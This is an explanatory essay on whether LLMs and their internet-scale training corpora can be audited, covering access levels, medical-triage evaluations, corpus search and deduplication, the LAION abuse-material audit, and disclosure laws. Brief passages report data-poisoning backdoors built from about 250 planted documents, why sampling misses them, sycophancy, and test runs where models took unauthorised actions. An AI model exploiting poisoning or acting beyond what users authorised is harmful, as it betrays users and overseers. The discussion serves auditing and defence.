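# The Auditability of Language Models Trained on Internet-Scale Data

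## What would an audit of a ChatGPT-scale model have to establish?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learned to do this from an enormous amount of writing, much of it copied from public websites, and people now use them to write software, look things up and ask about their health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build these models, publish test results and short descriptions of their methods, but not the training text or the numbers that make up the finished model. Users therefore have to rely on each company's account of its own model, and an audit is a way to check that account.

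*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something complies with standards set in advance. The standard may be a law, a company's own safety policy, or a single statement such as "we removed personal information before training". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities within an audit. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and evaluation measures some property of the system or the organisation that runs it. Audits of language models can concern safety, copyright, privacy or bias, and the law requires only some of these audits.

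Developers also audit themselves. According to Verma and colleagues, outsiders tend not to find the results credible, partly because each company audits differently and partly because companies rarely share their findings. In-house work is still the norm. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that it ran most of the evaluations itself, and it thanks outside testers for the rest.

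Auditability is the extent to which a system, its records and the access on offer make an independent check possible. People often confuse it with transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and with explainability, which is how well a person can understand the way it reaches its outputs. A company is being transparent when it publishes an annual report, and its finance director gives an explanation by telling shareholders in plain words why profits fell, but neither the report nor the explanation lets an outside accountant confirm that the money exists. For that, the accountant needs invoices, ledgers and bank statements that can be traced to one another, and permission to see them. Many of these records are never made public, so a company can publish very little and still be auditable.

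Developers have to keep good records before the auditor arrives. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable", and they report that AI developers often treat documenting their data as optional and slow in a fast-moving industry. It therefore helps to know what records could be left from making a model.

### How developers make a model, and what remains afterwards

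*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the best view of the whole process because it describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with its data, code, training logs and intermediate versions. Olmo 3 is less capable than the leading commercial models, but it was built in broadly the same order of steps, as far as commercial developers have described theirs.

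An audit starts with the training corpus, all the material a model trains on at any stage. Much of it comes from web crawls, which are pages collected by a program that follows links across the internet. The developer then deletes duplicates, filters out pages it judges to be poor, unlawful or too personal, and decides how heavily to weight each source. The Olmo team released both a pool of about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and the mix of about 6 trillion for its main training run. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, about three quarters of an English word on average.) The two differ because a mix can leave some documents out and repeat others. An auditor would want both, along with the filtering code and the provenance of each source, including where it came from, when, on what terms, and how it has been changed since.

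OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a model released that September, lists text from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from OpenAI's own crawler, material from partners, some users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, and synthetic text that OpenAI generated with its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A full account of the provenance of Astra's corpus would therefore have to include some information about the corpora of those three models.

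Pretraining comes next. The model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, with more or less random values. Given a stretch of text from the corpus, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. It does this by lowering the average value of a penalty, −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the true next token and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the true token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a "base model" that can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

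The Olmo team followed its main run with a shorter one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then another on long documents. All of this took about 47 days for the largest model. It leaves an auditor with the training code, the logs, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments. The other records matter largely because the weights contain no index of the documents that shaped them.

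Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In Olmo 3 it has three steps. The model first trains on examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, often an automatic check of whether the answer is correct, rewards success. Each step has its own dataset and checkpoint, and the last also has grading rules, which show what the developer was rewarding.

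Researchers already use such checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows two generations of Olmo models and a third open model, Apertus, through successive post-training steps to see how that training changes the way a model reads out information it represents internally. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows bias through all the stages of training. It reports that, for the smallest OLMo 2 model, the digital fingerprint of the main published file did not match the last checkpoint of the run that supposedly produced it, which may have contributed to a difference in performance at the start of post-training. The discrepancy was small, and it came to light only because OLMo, one of the most open projects in the field, had made both files public.

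Closed developers hold comparable material. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of its models during training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which it uses in some tests. It tells the public much less. The Sonnet 5 document is more than 140 pages long, but its section on training data and process is only two paragraphs.

The last stage is deployment. Users interact with a product that combines the model with standing instructions, filters that block some inputs or outputs, and tools such as web search. The company can change these instructions, filters and tools without changing the model's weights. The records for this stage are configuration files, version histories, usage logs and incident reports.

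The instructions and safeguards around a model can greatly affect its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which models worked in simulated office software with many chances to take actions the user had not authorised. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a bad outcome in 18.8% of runs on its own, and in 8.0% once OpenAI gave it written instructions on when to stop and ask the user. For Astra, the same instructions made little difference (3.4% against 3.0%). OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without the finished product's safeguards. That is a sensible way to examine the model, but an auditor vouching for the product needs to know whether a given result describes the model alone or the finished product.

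### Four kinds of access

The access a developer allows determines how much of this an auditor can use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The questions in the right-hand column are examples.

| Access | What the auditor can use | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choosing, and the outputs | Can I find a case where the model gives this dangerous advice? |
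| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | How close was the model to a different answer? |
| White-box | All the weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain the model | Does an ability the developer tried to remove come back after a little retraining? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Was this book in the corpus, and what did the company know before release? |

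A black-box audit can prove that a failure exists, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that none exists, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access who wants to show that a model doesn't answer conservatives and liberals differently can only collect conversations in which it didn't. White-box access lets the auditor also look for traces of the user's politics in the model's internal activity. If no statistical method can recover the user's politics from that activity, that is stronger evidence that the model will not adapt its answers to them, although the techniques for this kind of inspection are still imperfect.

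A developer can give auditors white-box access without handing over a copy of the model by letting them run whatever analyses they like on the developer's own servers. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. Outside-the-box access, which includes access to the training data, is separate from all these forms of model access. Having all the weights does not give an auditor a list of the training documents, and an auditor who has only the corpus cannot query the model. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have both kinds of access when the stakes call for close scrutiny.

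### Three claims, and a chatbot that gives medical advice

An auditor may have to check three things. The first is what a model trained on, such as whether the corpus held a particular newspaper's archive or patients' records. The second is how a stated version of the model behaves now, under stated conditions. The third, which buyers and regulators usually care about most, is how the model will behave in future use, with people and situations that were not in the test. These are easy to confuse, and medical advice shows why that is a mistake.

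OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York published a safety evaluation of the product, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes as the first independent one. They gave the chatbot written cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. In 51.6% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than a visit to the emergency department. Pulse, a British publication for doctors, reported OpenAI's response that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company continuously updates the model.

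Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how the headline number was produced. It came from 33 wrong answers out of 64, with four cases each tested in sixteen variants. The original test had also made the chatbot pick a letter from A to D and forbidden it to ask questions. The team could not access ChatGPT Health in its region, so it tested other models. In one experiment, the team described a single asthma emergency and changed only the form of the answer. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 trials when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could reply in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in none of the 25 letter trials and all 25 of the others. Two Claude models chose it in all 25 trials in both formats.

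GPT-5.2 had the same training corpus in all fifty of those trials. If OpenAI had proved that the corpus contained every current guideline on asthma, that would have supported a claim about the data, but no one could have used that proof to predict whether to expect 4 or 25. An auditor also can't identify the source of a correct answer about asthma from the answer alone, since it might derive from a licensed textbook, a pirated copy of it, a patients' forum or an old exam paper.

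Even the claim about present behaviour needs careful wording. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran the original study's cases on six models, the effect of format was reversed. On the four emergency cases, 17% of answers in the original format were counted as recommending care that was not urgent enough, compared with 50% when the models replied freely to a patient-style message. But all the free replies marked this way had told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders, limited to four categories, recorded as "within 24–48 hours". Whether that is a dangerous error is partly a medical judgement. The team did not test ChatGPT Health, so these results do not show that it is safe. They do show that the claim "fails in half of emergencies" depends on the question format and marking scheme as well as the model.

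Future use is even harder to audit. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenarios directly. People using those same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. In sixteen of thirty sampled conversations, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in nearly the same words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

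The models in that study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and newer ones may well be better at drawing out what a patient has not said, so the size of the gap could have changed a lot. But testing a model on complete, tidy descriptions still doesn't show how it handles incomplete ones, and Bean and colleagues found that neither exam-style questions nor simulated patients predicted how real people would fare. OpenAI cited continuous updates in defence of its product, but updates can equally make a favourable result out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it and its users change.

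The easiest evidence for an outsider to collect is a sample of a model's current answers. But the claims that most need checking are often about training data that the developer does not release, or about future conversations, and such a sample is not enough to settle either kind.

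## Can anyone inspect a corpus drawn from much of the public internet?

Some developers have come close to giving auditors their entire training corpus. Makers of "fully open" models publish their training data and the code that prepared it along with the weights. Makers of "open-weight" models publish the weights but often little about the data beyond its size. Ettinger and colleagues count Stanford's Marin, the Swiss model Apertus and their own Olmo as fully open. These models' corpora are large enough to show the difficulties an auditor would face even with full access.

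The Apertus model was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025, *Apertus*). Some of those tokens came from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered English web pages. One portion of FineWeb, the pages that a classifier rated as at least slightly educational, contains 4.8 trillion tokens (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld et al., 2025, *Getting Your Indices in a Row*). *Apertus* describes that portion as roughly a third of FineWeb, so the whole collection must contain about 15 trillion tokens.

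| Corpus | Tokens | Time for one person to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main training mix | 5.9 trillion | 34,000 years |
| Olmo 3, full pool of cleaned text | 9.3 trillion | 53,000 years |
| FineWeb | about 15 trillion | 85,000 years |
| Apertus | 15 trillion | 85,000 years |

The last column assumes three quarters of a word per token and a person who reads 250 words a minute without stopping. Fifteen trillion tokens make about 11 trillion words, which would take that person 45 billion minutes, or roughly 85,000 years, to read. Ten thousand people working forty-hour weeks with no holidays would need about 36 years. Between them, they would also need to know many languages, since about 40% of Apertus's pretraining text is not in English.

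Reading a random sample is the usual way around this kind of problem, and it works well for anything common. A thousand randomly chosen documents are enough to estimate what share of a corpus is advertising, say, to within about three percentage points. Rare documents are another matter. In one experiment, researchers needed only about 250 planted documents to give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Take a corpus of N = 10 billion documents, about the size of the Olmo 3 pool, and let K = 250 of them be harmful. If an auditor reads n documents at random, the chance of missing all the harmful ones is approximately

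(1 − n/N)ᴷ

For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, this has to come down to 0.05, so

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) = 10,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/250)) ≈ 119 million documents.

The average document in the Olmo 3 pool has about 930 tokens, so our tireless reader would need about 630 years to read the sample. It would most likely contain two or three of the 250 harmful documents, and the reader would still have to recognise them as harmful. To have a 95% chance of including all 250, the sample could leave out only about 2 million of the 10 billion documents. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues mention an earlier study of web data that used a million random pages. A sample of that size would have about a 2.5% chance of containing at least one of the 250 harmful documents.

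An auditor could therefore use a sample to check the claim "most of this corpus is English" but not the claim "this corpus contains no patients' records". To check the second kind of claim, a program has to search every document, and people review only what it finds.

### Searching the text

The fastest search tools rely on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that runs from that position to the end, as a dictionary sorts words. All the occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to one another in the list. A program finds them by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating. For a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, that takes about 42 steps.

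*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses an index of this kind to link a model's answers to its training text. The index covers all the training data of a 32-billion-parameter model from the previous Olmo generation, including the post-training data, for a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool first finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the corpus. It keeps about one stretch for every twenty tokens of the answer, favouring long ones with unusual words, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the conversation. In a test on 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, search and retrieval took about four and a half seconds per answer.

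In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model correctly solved a problem from an American mathematics competition, and the tool found a line of its calculation (the number of ways to choose four things from ten) verbatim in the post-training data. They warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output, and that it is not a citation for the output either. The matched documents are also not always relevant. On a relevance scale from 0 to 3, a human expert rating an earlier version of the tool gave the top-ranked document an average of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43.

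Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) includes a test on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many unrelated programs share. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival tool on a measure that would be 100 if the true source always came first. It did better than the rival on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. Differences in capitalization and punctuation also prevent matches. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports counts of set phrases in two open corpora. Each count is the sum of separate searches for the phrase with and without a capital letter, and with straight and curly apostrophes.

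An inverted index allows looser searches. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the documents in which each word occurs, so an auditor can ignore capitals and accents, let a word or two come between the search terms, or find pages that contain one phrase but not another. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built one with off-the-shelf software. It covered 8.6 trillion tokens, compared with 15.2 trillion in Apertus's full training data. The English web pages alone took up 12.7 terabytes, and their index needed another 1.3 times that much storage. All the work, including trial runs, took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the model. That is a small addition for a developer but a larger burden for an outside auditor, since the team did the work on one of the world's largest supercomputers.

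Interpreting the results is harder. The team searched for lists of slurs and obscenities and for 17 chemicals from a book on chemical weapons. More than 1.2 billion English documents contained at least one entry from the larger list of abusive words, but many of the most common matches were ordinary words about sex and, in other languages, words for dying or killing. The team points out that nobody could remove all such pages without badly damaging the model. The chemical search had the same problem, because glycerine and nitric acid appear in millions of harmless pages. The rarer compounds, which have few uses apart from weapons, were more informative, and the team found a substantial number of mentions outside English that a developer checking only the English text would have missed.

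Low counts need as much care. In Kabyle, a Berber language spoken in Algeria, the search found about a hundred documents with obscenities. But the corpus has little Kabyle text, and the Kabyle list had 22 entries, compared with 403 in the English one. An auditor can't tell from the count alone whether the text is clean or the list is too short. More broadly, any search is limited by what the auditor knows to look for. Someone who plants documents in a corpus is unlikely to use the phrases on a public list.

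### Counting and classifying

Other tools need no search term. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten English corpora, totaling more than 35 terabytes, that developers had used to train language models or image generators. It applied the same methods to every corpus, so its results are easier to compare than those of earlier audits, most of which covered one corpus.

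To find duplicates, they computed a short fingerprint of each document and counted how often each fingerprint came up. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, had at least one exact copy in the corpus. So did more than 60% of those in the Pile, although its makers had repeated some sources on purpose. The most frequent document in a third corpus, OSCAR, was a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, which appeared 1.8 million times. Many other duplicates were automatic messages that websites had returned in place of the page when they blocked the crawler.

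These fingerprints miss duplicates that differ by even a single character. The makers of C4, another of the ten, had already removed exact duplicates, and Elazar and colleagues found none. When they plotted the lengths of the documents, however, certain lengths were suspiciously common. The documents of those lengths were pages that websites had generated from templates, including a large set from a reverse phone directory, each with a different number. Approximate methods such as MinHash can catch near-copies like these. MinHash gives every document a set of small fingerprints, so that similar documents share many of them, but someone still has to decide how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates.

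For personal information, the team used pattern rules that recognise the typical form of an email address, phone number or internet (IP) address. In the largest corpus, mC4-en, they estimated 201 million email addresses, 4 billion phone numbers and 98 million IP addresses. They then checked a hundred random matches of each kind by hand, and the reliability of the rules varied enormously:

| Corpus | Genuine email addresses per 100 matches | Genuine phone numbers | Genuine IP addresses |
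|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 100 | 94 | 30 |
| mC4-en | 92 | 66 | 44 |
| The Pile | 43 | 65 | 48 |

In a corpus of image captions, a check found that only 7 of every 100 strings the rules flagged as phone numbers were real. Without this check, the totals would be close to meaningless. However, it measures only false alarms. The rules don't match an email address written as "jane at example dot com", so nobody can use these figures to estimate how much the rules missed.

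Toxic language has no typical form, so auditors use classifiers, small models that learn from labelled examples to score each document. Elazar and colleagues' classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus. A fixed list of toxic terms flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%, so its lowest figure was a hundredth of the classifier's.

Developers use the same kinds of classifier to clean their data, and an auditor who reads that a corpus "was filtered" should ask how. The Apertus team trained toxicity classifiers for nine of the model's 1,811 languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. This is a reasonable way to remove the worst material, but it removes the same share from a clean collection as from a foul one. The Olmo 3 team screened academic PDFs for personal information, using one language model to check the first page of each and then another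 to classify the type of document from the first 5,000 characters. These steps removed 4.9% of the documents. A file with an innocuous cover page and medical details on page three could presumably get through.

Elazar and colleagues also looked for contamination, the presence of test questions in the training corpus, which can inflate a model's scores. They searched four corpora for the test sets of 82 benchmarks and found no matches for 67 of them. RedPajama was the most contaminated and contained every question in COPA, a test of causal reasoning. The search counted a question only if all of its parts appeared in a single document, so it would have missed paraphrases. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) used a newer exact-search tool that covers 45.6 terabytes of text and found contamination in 12 widely used benchmarks.

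Audits like these can improve a corpus while people are still building it. The makers of Dolma, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 data, used early results from Elazar and colleagues to find bugs in their program for removing duplicates.

### Matching known illegal files: the LAION-5B audit

Some material is illegal even to look at, so auditors depend on lists that other organisations keep. The best-known case involves LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION published for training image generators. The makers of Stable Diffusion used parts of it. Its more than 5.85 billion entries contain captions and links to images on the public web, but not the images themselves (LAION, 2023).

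In December 2023, Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, an audit of the dataset for child sexual abuse material. Thiel used two kinds of fingerprint to compare the linked images with databases of known abuse images. Cryptographic hashes match only identical files, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA can also match resized or slightly edited copies. To find images that were not in the databases, Thiel searched for close neighbours of the known ones and used classifiers, then sent the candidates to outside bodies for verification. The researchers did not view the abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

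The audit found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, and LAION withdrew the dataset. But Thiel did not check all 5.85 billion entries. The search began with links that LAION's own classifier had flagged as probably unsafe, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). It was therefore less likely to find material that the classifier had wrongly marked as harmless.

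LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) reports comparing the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, and with Thiel's list, and removing 2,236 links. These include the 1,008 confirmed links, and LAION thinks most of the other 1,228 were dead by then. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, which is right for material those organisations already knew about but not for images that no one has reported.

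LAION could do this without opening any links because in early 2023 it had stored a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of every image for an unrelated study. Only 1,714 of the 3,114 hashes on Thiel's list matched. LAION does not explain the gap, but some files may have changed between the two dates, and even the smallest edit changes a file's hash. LAION had also screened the links before publishing the original dataset, and it concluded from the affair that the best current filters are not reliable enough on their own.

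Many people had already downloaded the old list, and the Stanford team noted that no central body hosts the images or can clean every copy. If LAION had removed only the illegal links, anyone with the old list could have compared it with the new one to find the abuse material. To hide the illegal links, LAION also removed tens of millions of links that were harmless or merely suspicious.

### Common Crawl and the moving web

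LAION took its links from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that is also the main source of most of the text corpora above. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest public crawl of the web, with hundreds of billions of pages collected since 2008 and a new release every month. Common Crawl pages make up 76% of the training mix for Olmo 3 and over 80% for some other models, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025).

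Common Crawl contains only part of the internet, though people often describe models trained on it as having trained on "the whole internet". Each developer also uses a different selection from it. Longpre and colleagues compared three corpora derived from Common Crawl. C4, which uses a single release from April 2019, draws on 15.9 million web domains, RefinedWeb (2008 to early 2023) on 33.2 million, and Dolma (2020 to mid-2023) on 45.2 million. Only 10.1 million domains appear in all three.

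The crawler also skips sites that ask it to in a file called robots.txt, and the number of such requests rose steeply once companies began collecting web pages for AI. Longpre and colleagues found that by April 2024, among the largest domains in C4, sites accounting for 13.3% of the tokens had blocked Common Crawl completely. Those pages are still in C4, because the crawler collected them in 2019, but a new crawl that respected the requests would not include them.

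The Apertus team retrieved the robots.txt files of the largest sites as they stood in January 2025 and retroactively deleted pages dating back to 2013 from any site that refused AI crawlers. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. Some sites had gone offline by then, and the team kept the pages of any site whose file it could not retrieve. Running the same program on the same archive a year earlier or later would have produced a different corpus.

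An auditor therefore can't reconstruct a corpus by visiting the addresses in it. Some pages will have disappeared, and others will have new text. If the developer stored what it collected, the auditor can examine those copies. With a list of links like LAION-5B, the auditor sees what each address holds now, which may differ from the training data.

Developers also throw away most of what they collect. Ettinger and colleagues give the figures for the web pages in Olmo 3:

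| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering out spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages and languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing passages that recur across pages | 9.7 billion |
| Main training mix | 3.15 billion |

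About one in eighty of the documents collected for Olmo 3 made it into the final mix. The share of distinct pages that survived was higher, because many of the discarded documents were repeat visits to the same page. Still, finding a newspaper article in Common Crawl is only weak evidence that a particular model trained on it. The surviving pages also did not count equally, because the team repeated pages with the highest scores from its quality classifier up to seven times. To check whether the filters had discarded one group's writing more often than another's, an auditor would need the rejected pages as well as the final corpus.

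Even the published version of a corpus may not be exactly what the model saw. The downloadable Olmo 3 mix is a reconstruction of the data sampled during training, although Ettinger and colleagues state that it includes every token the model trained on. In November 2026, *SwaFlow* used this mix to train its own models. It counted 6.35 trillion tokens where the Olmo team had counted 5.93 trillion, because the two teams' software splits text into tokens differently. The web portion also came with certain repeated passages marked for removal, but without instructions on how to remove them, so *SwaFlow* left them in. They made up 1.63% of the text but appeared in 14.3% of the documents, and the paper concluded that its corpus differed from the one behind the Olmo models. The difference did not affect *SwaFlow*'s experiments, but it would matter to an auditor who had to certify whether Olmo 3 had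 trained on one of those passages.

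## Why do developers keep the data closed, and what have laws and courts made them show?

Olmo 3's training corpus is public, although auditors may dispute which copy the model trained on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release theirs. OpenAI used to disclose more. For GPT-3, which came before ChatGPT, it published a table giving the size and weight of five sources, although it identified two collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2". It released nothing similar for GPT-4. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes the change to competition among the leading companies. Developers also have other reasons for keeping their data closed.

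### The reasons for secrecy

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, set out the commercial argument when it sued California over a disclosure law in December 2025. Its complaint described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports an example from the same filing: if OpenAI discovered that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, it would almost certainly acquire that dataset too, and xAI would do the same in its place. This is a fair point. Finding out which data improves a model takes expensive experiments, and a competitor who could simply read the answer would save much of the expense.

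The argument is much stronger for some facts than for others, though. Every developer knows about Common Crawl, so a company gives little away by naming it. The proportions of a data mix, the rules of a filter or the name of an obscure archive could be commercially valuable. That is a reason to withhold them from competitors, but not necessarily from auditors. Accountants see their clients' secrets under a duty of confidentiality, and someone inspecting training data could work under the same duty.

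Copyright is probably the more pressing worry for a developer's lawyers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a suit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, so the company's liability depended on how it had obtained the books. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such litigation has given developers an incentive to be opaque about their datasets. While the law is unsettled, a company that names its sources gives evidence to people who might sue it, and a competitor that stays silent avoids that risk, so no developer wants to be the first to disclose.

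That gives a single company good reason to keep quiet, but it also supports a law that makes all of them disclose at once. OpenAI has opposed one version of such a law. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright counsel, Mark Gray, urged California legislators not to make companies tell writers and artists whether a model had trained on their work. Gray pointed to OpenAI's contracts with news organisations such as the Associated Press. Such contracts may satisfy large publishers, but they don't help a novelist or photographer who has no contract and can't find out whether they have grounds for complaint.

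Privacy is the best argument against publishing a whole corpus. Web text contains many email addresses and phone numbers, and publishing a corpus would distribute them again, including some that people had since taken down. But the people with the strongest interest in privacy also want to know what a company holds about them. Researchers at two California universities sent formal requests for personal data to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* reports that none of the replies addressed the request for training data.

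Some data comes with a confidentiality clause. A publisher that sells its archive to one developer may not want the next buyer to know the price, or even that there was a sale. European regulators have largely accepted this, reasoning that the rights holders are parties to the contract and already know about it. That protects the publisher's interests but not those of a hospital that wants to know whether a medical chatbot was trained on current textbooks. Developers could solve much of the problem by writing an exception for auditors into future contracts.

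Disclosure can also help attackers. A list of the sites a developer crawls most heavily would show an attacker where to plant the few hundred documents needed for a backdoor, and a detailed description of the filters would help the attacker get past them. But attackers can guess many of the popular sites anyway, and secrecy also keeps the data from people who might find the planted documents. The Center for AI and Digital Policy and other supporters of California's law told an appeals court that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The security argument is therefore a good reason to withhold a filter's exact settings, but a poor one for withholding the name of a public dataset.

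Finally, a developer may not have the records. For models released before August 2025, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lets a provider leave a gap in its published summary if, despite its best efforts, the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. The provider must identify and justify the gap. This is reasonable for old models, since a developer can't disclose records it never kept. But a developer without records also can't support its own claims about the data, such as a claim to have removed personal information.

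Developers have not become more forthcoming on their own. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed the questions between editions, so the drop does not reflect the companies' behaviour alone. Orr reports that the composition of training data remained among the most opaque areas, particularly how companies acquire the data and what its characteristics are.

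### California's twelve topics

California enacted AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. The developer must post documentation about the training data on its website, and again before each substantial update. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the duty seems to cover companies that materially modify someone else's model, as well as the makers of large models.

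The core of the documentation is a "high-level summary" of the datasets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the twelve topics the summary must cover. OpenAI's whole response, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is a page of a few paragraphs that covers all its systems together. The right-hand column gives examples of what an auditor would need in order to check a claim on each topic.

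| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, synthetic data | Names of datasets, websites and partners, with dates |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world | The reason for adding each source, and the tests behind the decision |
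| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | Tokens from each source, and how often each was repeated |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | A breakdown by language, kind of document and stage of training |
| Intellectual property | Some may be protected by copyright, some is in the public domain | A way to look up a given work |
| Purchase or licence | Data accessed through partners | The licensed works and the terms |
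| Personal information | May include some, after steps to reduce it | The detection method and its measured error rate |
| Aggregate consumer information | May include some | The kinds of record and their source |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy | The filtering code, its settings and a sample of what it rejected |
| Period of collection | Since about 2018, continuing | A date for each source |
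| First use | 2021 | The first model trained on each dataset |
| Synthetic data | Yes | The models that generated it, their instructions and its share of the total |

OpenAI touched on all twelve topics, but an auditor could test almost none of its answers. Even if every sentence were proven true, the auditor still wouldn't know whether a particular book or medical record was in the corpus, or which of OpenAI's models trained on it. Popular AI describes xAI's California disclosure similarly, saying it names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and material from third parties.

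The statute doesn't define "high-level", and Popular AI notes that the law sets no penalties. To enforce it, California would probably have to bring a case under its Unfair Competition Law, and the state's justice department has asked for money for monitoring and enforcement. Until a regulator or court requires more, developers will tend to copy one another's disclosures. Goodwin observed that many had been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish, and expected them to follow those examples.

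### xAI v. Bonta

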